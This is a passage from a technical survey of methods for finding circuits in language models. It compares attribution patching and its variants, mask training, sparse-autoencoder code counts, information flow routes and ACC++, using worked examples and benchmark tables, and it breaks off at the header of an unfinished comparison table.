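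To check how well EAP estimates real ablations, Syed and colleagues patched every edge of the small Docstring model and compared the measured effects with EAP's estimates. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). For one edge whose effect EAP had badly overestimated, they moved the activation gradually from clean to corrupted. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the clean end overstated the full effect. EAP still recovered the published circuits about as well as ACDC did, or better. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

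EAP also works outside transformers. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied it to Mamba, a recurrent model whose layers also add their outputs to a residual stream. They took the gradients from a run with every edge corrupted instead of from the clean run.

### Why KL divergence gives EAP nothing to work with

KL divergence works as a metric for ACDC because ACDC computes it after removing an edge. EAP takes its gradients before any ablation, when the divergence is at its minimum of 0, so the gradients are also 0 and cannot be used to rank edges.

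If *p* is the full model's probability for a token and *q* is the altered model's, the slope of the divergence with respect to the token's logit in the altered model is *q* − *p*. In the clean run, *q* equals *p* for every token, so all the gradients are 0, and every edge gets a score of 0 however much damage cutting it would do. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using task metrics such as logit difference.

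### Averaging the gradient along the way

A slope of 0 can mislead with other metrics too. Suppose a metric equals min(*a*, 1), where *a* is an activation that is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the metric is flat when *a* is above 1, so attribution patching multiplies a slope of 0 by a distance of −2 and estimates an effect of 0.

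Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score a model's inputs, averages the slope at several points between the two values. The slope is 1 at 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 at 1.25 and 1.75. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the true effect of −1.

| Where the slope comes from | Average slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value, 2 | 0 | 0 |
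| Corrupted value, 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Clean and corrupted values | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The last row follows the spacing in EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their score for the edge from *u* to *v* is:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

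In this formula, *e* and *e′* are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, *L* is the loss (for example, the task metric times −1), and *m* is now the number of steps, usually five. At each step, the model processes a blend of the two prompts, and a backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. With one step, the method is plain EAP. KL divergence becomes usable because the model's predictions on a blended prompt differ from those on the clean one.

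EAP-IG-inputs, the version from Hanna and colleagues, directly blends only the token vectors. Every later activation changes as a result, but not necessarily in a straight line from its clean value to its corrupted value. EAP-IG-activations, which comes from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits, instead sets a node's output partway between its clean and corrupted values, as in the worked example, and then recomputes the later layers.

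Blending activations is slower than blending inputs because nodes in different layers need separate runs. Blending an early layer's output means that later layers no longer receive clean activations. *MIB* reports that the number of forward passes is proportional to the number of steps for EAP-IG-inputs, and to the number of steps times the number of layers for EAP-IG-activations. With five steps in a 12-layer model, that is roughly five passes compared with 60.

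Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, measuring faithfulness, here the share of the full model's performance that the circuit retains. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task. The largest gap was on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. The task depends on the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, which EAP had scored too low. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used logit difference, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

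EAP-IG's intermediate steps may matter less than using gradients from a second prompt. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging only the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, as in the third row of the table. EAP-IG beat this average on only one of the six tasks, subject–verb agreement.

It is unclear whether EAP-IG works better than EAP because it estimates ablation more accurately. Its scores correlated with exact patching at above 0.8 on every task, higher than EAP's. But when Hanna and colleagues ranked all edges, EAP's order was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's order was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its scores can also vary with the prompts and settings used.

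### Correcting the slope

Two newer methods keep the basic form of attribution patching but change its estimate. One corrects for the metric's curvature, and the other replaces the gradient.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the next term of the Taylor series. If δ is the change from the clean activation *a* to the corrupted one and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes:

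$$\nabla m(a)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

If the metric is *a*² and *a* changes from a clean value of 1 to a corrupted value of 0, the true effect is −1. Attribution patching estimates −2, because the slope at *a* = 1 is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 and gives the right answer. The correction would not help with min(*a*, 1) at a clean value of 2, because the slope and second derivative are both 0 there. A multi-step version can handle such cases by taking the slope and curvature at several points between the clean and corrupted values.

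Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Correcting only for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two measures were almost uncorrelated.

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

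| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, the corrupted activations were so far from the clean ones that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

The correction needs extra backward passes for each component, so Zhang and Wang use it selectively. They divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and correct only components with a high ratio. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. One head that copies information about duplicate names ranked seventh by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, above their suggested cut-off of 0.3, and the correction moved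 it up to 12th. In a test on Pythia-410M, the cut-off caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the components it flagged had badly wrong estimates.

A method that scores nodes more accurately does not necessarily find better circuits of edges. Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, which modifies gradients and was designed to find faithful circuits of edges. Its node scores were less accurate than those from plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

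Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keeps the change in activation but multiplies it by a different coefficient. The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes a model's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the components that contributed. In practice, this means running an ordinary backward pass while treating certain quantities as constants:

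- For an activation function, RelP writes the output as the input times a factor, and holds the factor constant.
- For layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, it holds the divisor constant.
- For attention, it holds the attention weights constant.

The first of these rules gives the right answer for min(*a*, 1) when patching changes *a* from 2 to 0. At *a* = 2 the output is 1, so the factor is 0.5 and the estimated effect is 0.5 × −2 = −1. But the rule can also be wrong where the gradient is right. If the corrupted value were 1 instead of 0, patching would have no effect. The gradient would correctly give 0, while the relevance rule would give 0.5 × −1 = −0.5.

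RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in eight models with up to seven billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were large for MLPs and the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs.

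The attention rule may be part of the reason. It holds the attention weights constant, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit work. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that choosing the attention rules more carefully could improve the results, but choosing rules for each architecture is extra work that gradients do not require.

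### Training a mask

Mask-based methods turn the search for a circuit into a training problem. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each node or edge gets a mask value *z* between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves its activation intact, 0 replaces it completely, and values in between blend the two. Training adjusts the mask values to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\text{loss} = D_{\text{KL}}(G \parallel H_z) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(z)$$

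The first term measures faithfulness by comparing the masked model, *H*, with the full model, *G*. The second encourages sparsity by penalizing each component or edge that is kept. The number λ sets the balance between them. KL divergence works here because the masked model already differs from the full one, so the gradients are not all 0. After training, the researcher rounds each mask value to 0 or 1.

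Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced Subnetwork Probing (SP) in a 2021 paper. They used masks to test whether part of a network contained enough information for a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Conmy and colleagues adapted SP to circuits by removing the probe, using KL divergence for the faithfulness term, and blending clean activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros. Their version masks nodes, so it can show whether a whole head matters but not which of its connections do.

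Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge its own mask value. The input of node *i* becomes:

$$\text{input}_i = \sum_j \big(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)$$

In this formula, *y* is the output of an earlier node *j* in the masked run and *ỹ* is its output on the corrupted prompt. Each receiver gets a different mixture of these outputs, so the nodes can no longer read from one shared residual stream. The program has to store all earlier outputs separately and recombine them for each receiver, which takes more memory.

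Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of edges to remove and raise it gradually during training. They also add a mask for each node, which multiplies the masks on all its outgoing edges. They had difficulty removing enough edges with edge masks alone, and the node masks let them remove many at once.

Rounding is safe only if most values are already close to 0 or 1. Edge Pruning encourages this by drawing each mask value at random from a distribution that training adjusts. The drawn values range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the method clips them to between 0 and 1. As a result, many values are exactly 0 or 1, and the sparsity term can count the edges that are at least partly open.

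Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. All the circuits kept about 3.4% of the edges, and each run used one Nvidia H100:

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

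For comparison, guessing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning has an advantage in this test because it trains directly on KL divergence, which EAP cannot use. Its running time barely grows with more prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed.

Edge Pruning, run on 32 H100 GPUs, also found circuits in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". With three worked examples in the prompt, the full model was right 89.25% of the time, and a circuit with 1,464 of the model's 3.9 million edges was right 87.25% of the time.

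Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), by Li and Janson, is closer to integrated gradients. During training, it draws the degree of ablation for an edge at random from the whole range between intact and fully ablated, and takes the gradient at that point. If α is 1 for an intact edge and 0 for an ablated one, the average gradient over a uniform draw is the full effect of ablation:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha = L(\alpha = 1) - L(\alpha = 0)$$

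A single draw can be far off, but the draws are right on average. In the min(*a*, 1) example, half the draws would give a slope of 0 and half a slope of 1. UGS samples many edges at once, so each edge's estimate also reflects the state of the other edges. Training can adjust the replacement values along with the mask, which makes optimal ablation practical for finding circuits. Memory is the main obstacle. *MIB* could run UGS only on its smaller models, where UGS was competitive with EAP-IG but not consistently better.

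### Scoring edges singly or together

Attribution methods score each edge as if it were the only one ablated, then combine the highest-scoring edges into a circuit. Testing that circuit means ablating everything outside it at once, and *MIB* points out that the effects of separate ablations may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. Exact patching of single edges has the same weakness. Mask training tests combinations directly, because the loss depends on all the mask values.

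Suppose two heads, A and B, form an OR circuit. Each outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is min(A + B, 1). Exact patching of one head at a time gives both a score of 0, and so does attribution patching, because the metric is flat at A + B = 2. A circuit made from these scores would leave out both heads and lose the behaviour.

A mask would keep one of them. In this example, the faithfulness loss is 1 minus the metric, and each head costs 0.1 to keep:

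| Heads kept | Metric | Faithfulness loss | Sparsity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mask finds a working circuit but keeps only one of two heads that do the same job, much as ACDC does with an OR gate. Which head it keeps depends on the details of training. Setting both mask values to 0.5 would also keep the metric at 1. If the sparsity term adds up the mask values, the penalty is 0.1, the same as for keeping one head, and rounding could then remove both. If the term counts every mask value above 0, as Edge Pruning's does, the penalty is 0.2, and training can reduce it by closing one mask and fully opening the other.

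The two kinds of EAP-IG also score these heads differently. EAP-IG-activations blends A's activation while B stays at 1, and vice versa. The metric stays flat, so both heads score 0. EAP-IG-inputs blends the prompts, which lowers A and B together. If both fall linearly, the metric's slope with respect to each head is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so with enough steps each head scores 0.5. EAP-IG-inputs can therefore detect redundant heads that exact patching misses, even though it scores each edge separately.

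### A score that needs no corrupted prompts

Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, introduced, also uses gradients but does not estimate the effect of an ablation. It looks for components whose gradients follow a consistent pattern across many examples of a task. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations, and the method works in three stages:

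1. Take 100 examples of the task, each in five paraphrases, and average the gradients over the paraphrases. Effects that come only from the wording tend to cancel out.
2. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, apply singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which the gradients vary. Keep enough directions to account for 95% of the total squared size of the gradients.
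3. Score each component by multiplying two numbers. One measures how consistently the gradients of the whole attention or MLP block point the same way across examples. The other is the component's share of the main directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

For the first number, SCA scales each example's gradient to length 1, averages the scaled gradients and takes the length of the average. If all the gradients point the same way, the result is 1. For two gradients at right angles, it is about 0.71. All heads in a layer get the same first number, so only the second number can differ between them.

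SCA ranks 168 units in GPT-2 small, which are the 144 heads and two weight matrices from each MLP. It does not score edges. It doesn't need corrupted prompts for scoring, but it does need paraphrases and a task loss such as logit difference, so the researcher still has to decide what the behaviour is.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They replaced the activations of the highest-ranked heads with corrupted ones and measured how quickly performance fell. SCA did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and it did better over the first ten heads on four of the six tasks in their main comparison. On IOI, its ten highest-ranked heads were all in the 26-head reference circuit, as were EAP-IG's. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than ranking them at random.

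## How can counts of co-occurring codes identify heads without ablation?

O'Neill and Bui's method compares the codes that each attention head produces on two sets of prompts. It doesn't need a task loss or the model's gradients, both of which SCA requires.

### From head outputs to codes

For each task, O'Neill and Bui wrote 250 positive prompts, which the model should need the circuit to complete, and 250 negative prompts, which have similar wording but no right answer. They then turned the head outputs into codes:

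1. Run every prompt through the model and save each head's output. A head produces one vector per token, so take the average over all tokens. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 144 vectors per prompt, one for each head.
2. Train a small sparse autoencoder on the vectors from 10 prompts, half of them positive. All heads share the same autoencoder.
3. Pass the vectors from all the prompts through the autoencoder. For each vector, keep only the index of the most active feature, which is the head's code on that prompt.

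With *h* for a head's averaged output and *ĥ* for the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the features *z*, the training loss and the code *c* are:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E(h - b) + b_E\big)$$

$$\text{loss} = \sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|, \qquad c = \arg\max_j z_j$$

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. This autoencoder usually has 200 features for an input of 768 numbers, so it has to compress the input. The idea is that it can only reconstruct both sets of prompts well if its few features capture the differences between them. Most sparse autoencoders have more features than input numbers and train on millions of activations.

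Reducing a vector to a code discards much of its information. If three features have activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the code is 2, and it would still be 2 if the third activation fell to 0.

### Scoring single heads

The node-level version looks at each head separately. If *P* is the set of codes that head *i* has on positive prompts and *N* is the set it has on negative prompts, the score is the number of codes that appear only on positive prompts, divided by the number of all codes:

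$$u_i = \frac{|P_i \setminus N_i|}{|P_i \cup N_i|}$$

Here is a made-up example with three heads and six prompts:

| Head | Codes on positive prompts | Codes on negative prompts | Positive-only codes | Node score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 7 | 1/2 |
| B | 2, 2, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | None | 0 |

The score counts distinct codes, so head A would also score 1/2 if code 7 had appeared on only one prompt.

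The division is optional. O'Neill and Bui added it because a head with highly varied output could have many positive-only codes regardless of the task, along with many negative-only ones. In their tests, the division slightly lowered the AUC on IOI and Docstring and slightly raised it on Greater-Than.

The last step is to apply a softmax to the scores and keep every head above a threshold θ:

$$\text{softmax}(u)_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

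A softmax over all heads keeps them in the same order, so it changes the scale of the threshold but not the AUC. On IOI, the threshold that best matched the reference circuit was 6.26 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about *e*⁻³⁵, so a head qualifies if its count of positive-only codes is within about 35 of the highest count. For Greater-Than, the best cut-off was about 34 below the highest count. O'Neill and Bui suggest that one threshold might therefore work for any circuit, but for Docstring, which uses a smaller model, the best cut-off was only about 16 below.

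Applying the softmax within each layer can change the order of the heads. If one head in a layer of 12 has a single positive-only code and the others have none, it gets *e*/(*e* + 11), or 0.20. If all 12 heads in another layer have ten positive-only codes, each gets 0.08. The softmax over all heads gave a higher AUC than the per-layer softmax on all three tasks.

### Counting pairs of codes

The edge-level version looks for pairs of codes that two heads produce on the same prompt. Let *C*⁺(*a*, *b*) be the number of positive prompts on which the first head has code *a* and the second has code *b*, and let *C*⁻(*a*, *b*) be the same count for negative prompts. The co-occurrence count for two heads is the sum over pairs of codes that never occur on a negative prompt:

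$$U_{h_1,h_2} = \sum_{a,b\,:\;C^-(a,b)=0} C^+(a,b)$$

In the example above, heads A and B have the pair (7, 2) on two positive prompts and (3, 4) on the third. They also have (3, 4) on every negative prompt, so it doesn't count, and *U* is 2.

Co-occurrence counts can detect combinations that node scores miss. Suppose one head has codes 1 and 6, in that order, on two positive prompts and again on two negative prompts. A second head has codes 8 and 9 on the positive prompts and 9 and 8 on the negative ones. Neither head has a positive-only code, so both have a node score of 0. But the pairs (1, 8) and (6, 9) occur only on positive prompts, which gives a *U* of 2.

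A pair can also have a high count when only one of its heads responds to the task. Head C in the table has the same code on every prompt, yet its count with head A is 2, the same as A's count with B, because the code pair (7, 5) never occurs on a negative prompt. Whenever a head has a positive-only code, all of its pairs on that prompt are positive-only too, so a single responsive head raises the counts of all its pairs.

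O'Neill and Bui then convert the counts for pairs into a score for each head:

1. Rank all pairs of heads by *U* and keep the top half. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, so this keeps 5,148.
2. Count how many of the remaining pairs each head appears in.
3. Apply a softmax to these numbers and keep the heads above a threshold.

Suppose the pairs among four heads have these counts: A–B 9, A–C 7, A–D 6, B–C 4, B–D 3 and C–D 0. The top half of the pairs is A–B, A–C and A–D, so A appears three times and the others once each. Applying the softmax to these appearance counts gives A 0.71 and each of the others 0.10. B, C and D are tied, although B's pairs had higher counts than D's.

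Without the cut in the first step, every head would appear equally often and get the same score. Keeping other fractions of the pairs gave similar results, except when almost none or almost all were kept. O'Neill and Bui also tried ranking pairs by the entropy of their codes, a measure of how evenly spread the combinations are, but the AUC on IOI never rose above 0.50.

### Comparison with ACDC, HISP and SP

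O'Neill and Bui compared their AUCs with those Conmy and colleagues had obtained for three earlier methods. In the table below, the AUCs for the earlier methods use logit difference and corrupted activations. The last two columns give the code method's AUCs, first with the same settings for every task and then with settings tuned for each task.

| Task | ACDC | HISP | SP | Codes, fixed settings | Codes, tuned |
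|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring, nodes | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.915 | 0.945 |
| Greater-Than, nodes | 0.766 | 0.631 | 0.811 | 0.832 | 0.821 |
| IOI, nodes | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| Docstring, edges | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Greater-Than, edges | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.856 | 0.963 |
| IOI, edges | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.840 | 0.863 |

In the main comparison, which averages over two metrics, the code method led in every case except against ACDC on Docstring edges. In this table, with fixed settings, both ACDC and SP did better than the code method on Docstring, for nodes as well as edges. Tuning puts the code method narrowly ahead, but the search chose the settings with the highest node-level AUC against the reference circuit, and a researcher studying a new behaviour would not have a reference circuit.

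Some of the other leads are also small. On IOI edges, the fixed-settings method leads HISP by 0.004, but its results vary by about 0.016 between runs. On Greater-Than nodes, it leads SP by 0.021, with a variation of 0.058. Its lead on IOI nodes is more convincing, at 0.056 with a variation of 0.016.

### Testing the circuits

Finding these circuits takes no ablation, but O'Neill and Bui did use ablation to test them. They replaced the outputs of all heads outside a circuit with corrupted activations and measured the model's performance:

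| Heads left intact | IOI heads | Logit difference | Greater-Than heads | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 | 144 | 0.770 |
| Reference circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 9 | 0.713 |
| Circuit found from codes | 40 | 3.62 | 29 | 0.765 |
| Random heads outside that circuit | 40 | −2.23 | 29 | −0.379 |
| None | 0 | −3.55 | 0 | −0.403 |

Unlike random heads, the circuits found from codes preserve the behaviour. On both tasks, they match the full model's performance more closely than the reference circuit does. But they are also larger, with 14 more heads than the reference on IOI and more than three times as many on Greater-Than. The threshold was chosen to best match the reference circuit, so the test does not show whether a researcher could have chosen a good size without a reference circuit.

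The IOI circuit includes both Negative Name Mover Heads, which ACDC finds only at a very low threshold. In the Greater-Than circuit, several of the extra heads are in layers 10 and 11, where Hanna and colleagues attribute the work to MLPs. O'Neill and Bui could not say whether these heads do anything useful. On Docstring, their method left out two first-layer heads that are in the published circuit, but Conmy and colleagues had also concluded that both were irrelevant to the task.

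O'Neill and Bui also built circuits by adding heads one at a time, in order of score. These circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's at every size on both IOI and Greater-Than.

Two further tests are less informative. The method reached a perfect AUC on four small transformers made with Tracr, a program that compiles human-readable code into transformer weights. A compiled model performs only one task, so no prompt can switch its circuit off. O'Neill and Bui therefore made negative examples by zeroing the activations of components in the circuit and adding noise to the others, which meant the data already separated the circuit from the rest of the model. In a two-layer transformer, the method needed 12 to 15 of the 16 heads to reproduce the full model's predictions on repeated sequences, so it excluded very few.

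Training the autoencoder, computing the codes and trying every threshold usually took less than 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and less than a minute for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). ACDC can take hours on IOI, but EAP also takes only seconds on a small set of prompts.

### Is the autoencoder necessary?

If a head behaves differently on positive and negative prompts, its raw outputs should differ. O'Neill and Bui tested a simpler ranking that uses these outputs instead of codes. They averaged each head's outputs separately over the positive and negative prompts, then ranked heads by the size of the difference between the averages. With 10 prompts, this ranking was worse than the one from codes. With about 500, its AUC rose to between 0.80 and 0.85 on IOI and Greater-Than, close to the 0.853 and 0.832 from codes. On Docstring, more prompts made the ranking from raw outputs worse.

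The autoencoder's main advantage on IOI therefore seems to be that it needs less data, since 10 prompts were almost enough both to train it and to count codes. On Greater-Than, counting codes worked well only with all 500 prompts, so there is little sign of an advantage there.

Training the autoencoder on more prompts did not help on any task and lowered the AUC on IOI and Greater-Than. The best results came from 5 to 10 prompts. O'Neill and Bui also added a training term to push positive and negative examples apart, but this made the results worse.

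### The choice of negative prompts

The method needs no task metric, but the negative prompts do much of the same job, because they determine which differences count. For Greater-Than, O'Neill and Bui compared five kinds:

- dates in which the end century comes before the start century
- a start year ending in 01
- random letters in place of the last two digits of the start year
- unrelated sentences, such as "I've got a lovely bunch of" followed by a noun
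- ordinary Greater-Than prompts with different dates

The impossible dates worked best as negative prompts, and the unrelated sentences did considerably worse. The most useful negative prompts seem to stay close to the positive ones while switching the circuit off. But before finding the circuit, it is hard to know whether a prompt switches it off.

However, using similar positive and negative prompts can make some of the circuit's heads harder to identify. A head that detects names, for example, may do the same thing on positive and negative IOI prompts because both contain names, so it has few positive-only codes even if the circuit depends on it. O'Neill and Bui tried to correct for this by adding "easy negatives", random pieces of text, to the autoencoder's training data. The AUC on IOI fell, possibly because the autoencoder used its limited features to represent text unrelated to the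 task.

### What the codes leave out

The codes cover only attention heads, so the method cannot find MLPs, which is a serious gap for Greater-Than.

Averaging a head's output over tokens removes information about position, so two heads that write the same vector at different tokens get the same average. If a head's output changes at only one of 15 tokens, the average changes by a fifteenth as much, which may not be enough to change the code.

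Co-occurrence counts also have no direction, since the count for heads A and B is the same whichever comes first. Two heads in the same layer can have a high count even though neither can receive the other's output. O'Neill and Bui draw their circuits by connecting every selected head in one layer to every selected head in the next.

Most importantly, a code describes a head's output, not its effect. Suppose a late head copies the signal that a name is repeated but writes it in a direction that no later component reads. Its codes could differ sharply between positive and negative prompts, even though ablating it would change nothing. The features may also follow differences that are mostly unrelated to the task. In an exploratory test on Greater-Than prompts, the autoencoder's activations separated almost perfectly by century but only loosely by start year, even though the start year determines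 the answer.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also uses statistical relationships instead of ablations. Its method, CircuitLasso, connects sparse autoencoder features using the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero. These features are finer units than whole heads, but a regression coefficient still measures how well one feature predicts another, which can differ from how much changing the first feature affects the second.

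### Scoring edges by similarity

The code method needs many prompts to score a head. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score the edges for a single prediction, using vectors from one forward pass. In their graph, the nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token and layer, and the edges are the operations that carry information between them. Each state *y* is a sum of incoming vectors, *z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ, and a vector gets a high score if it is close to the total:

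$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If *z*₁ is (3, 0) and *z*₂ is (1, 1), their total *y* is (4, 1), which has a size of 5. *z*₁ is 2 away from *y* and *z*₂ is 3 away, so their proximities are 3 and 2, and their importance scores are 0.6 and 0.4. A vector that points directly against the total gets 0, however large it is.

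The search starts at the final state of the last token. It keeps the incoming edges above a threshold, moves to the states they come from, and repeats. Ferrando and Voita report that this takes 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. The formula treats attention weights as constants, so its scores include the information a head copies but not the effect of earlier components on where that head attends.

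On IOI, the routes include most of the heads in the reference circuit, along with several that are active on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita remove those general-purpose heads by subtracting how often each head is active on prompts with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, likewise reports that the method tends to find larger circuits and more generic components than path patching. The method's advantage is that it doesn't need matched pairs of prompts.

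O'Neill and Bui were concerned that the Greater-Than circuit remains active when the start year ends in 01, and the routes support this concern. Changing the start year's ending to 01 left the same heads active, but changing it to 00 made the heads in the reference circuit less important.

*MIB* calls information flow routes a non-causal method, and its tests show why that matters. One of its scores measures how far a method's circuits are from the full model's performance, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better:

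| Model, on IOI | Information flow routes | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.74 |

EAP scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small. In the two largest models, the routes did worse than random scores at preserving the behaviour. But in a model trained for the benchmark to contain a known IOI circuit, the method ranked edges with an AUC of 0.71, the same as EAP-IG-inputs.

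### Tracing why a head attends where it does

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses ACC++ to find which earlier components made a head attend from one token to another. ACC++ starts with the attention weights, which the information flow routes method holds constant. It needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompts.

If *x_d* is the residual stream at the token that attends and *x_s* is the stream at the token it attends to, the head's attention score before the softmax is:

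$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \big(x_d^\top u_k\big)\,\sigma_k\,\big(v_k^\top x_s\big)$$

The matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits it into pairs of directions, *u* and *v*, each with a strength σ. Since the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the score splits into one term for each combination of an earlier component and a direction. Franco and colleagues call these combinations signals, and trace them as follows:

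1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight. The weight depends on competition between tokens, so a signal that raises every token's score equally contributes nothing.
2. Remove signals from the calculation, largest contribution first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
3. Repeat the process for the attention heads that sent those signals.

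The trace begins with components that directly affect the logits of interest. The threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 times the average attention weight.

Suppose a head can attend to five tokens, and three signals contribute 2, 1 and 0.5 to the scaled score for "Mary". The other four tokens have scores of 0. The weight on "Mary" is *e*³·⁵/(*e*³·⁵ + 4), or 0.89. The average weight is 0.2, so a threshold of 2.5 times the average is 0.5. Removing the first signal lowers the weight to 0.53. Removing the second as well lowers it to 0.29, which is below the threshold, so only those two signals become edges.

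Removing a signal resembles ablation, but it changes only the calculation of one attention weight. The rest of the model doesn't run again, so the test shows what the head's attention depends on but doesn't measure how much the final answer depends on that head. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately and found that ablating the signals in the model changed performance on IOI more than ablating random signals did.

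For GPT-2 small on IOI, the circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, with a component counted as a separate node at each token. An earlier version of the method, which removed signals using a linear approximation of the attention weight, gave 205 nodes and 639 edges. The circuits overlapped substantially with those from path patching, ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning.

ACC++ produces a separate circuit for each prompt, which can reveal differences that a single circuit for the whole task hides. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits formed two groups, depending on which of the two names came first. One Name Mover Head was in both groups but received very different signals in each. When the right answer was the second name, several earlier heads marked it with a signal automatically summarised as the second item in a pair. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the instability in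 circuits for a task comes from systematic differences between prompt templates.

ACC++ can include an MLP that sends a signal to a head, but it does not trace what caused the MLP to send it. The threshold is also a rule of thumb based on the distribution of attention weights in each model and dataset, and a lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

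## Do these importance measures measure the same thing?

Researchers use ablation effects, gradient estimates, learned masks, code counts and vector similarities to decide which heads and edges belong to a circuit, but these measure different things in different units.

| Measure | Question it answers | Unit of the score | Has a sign? | Needs a task metric? | Depends on other ablations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
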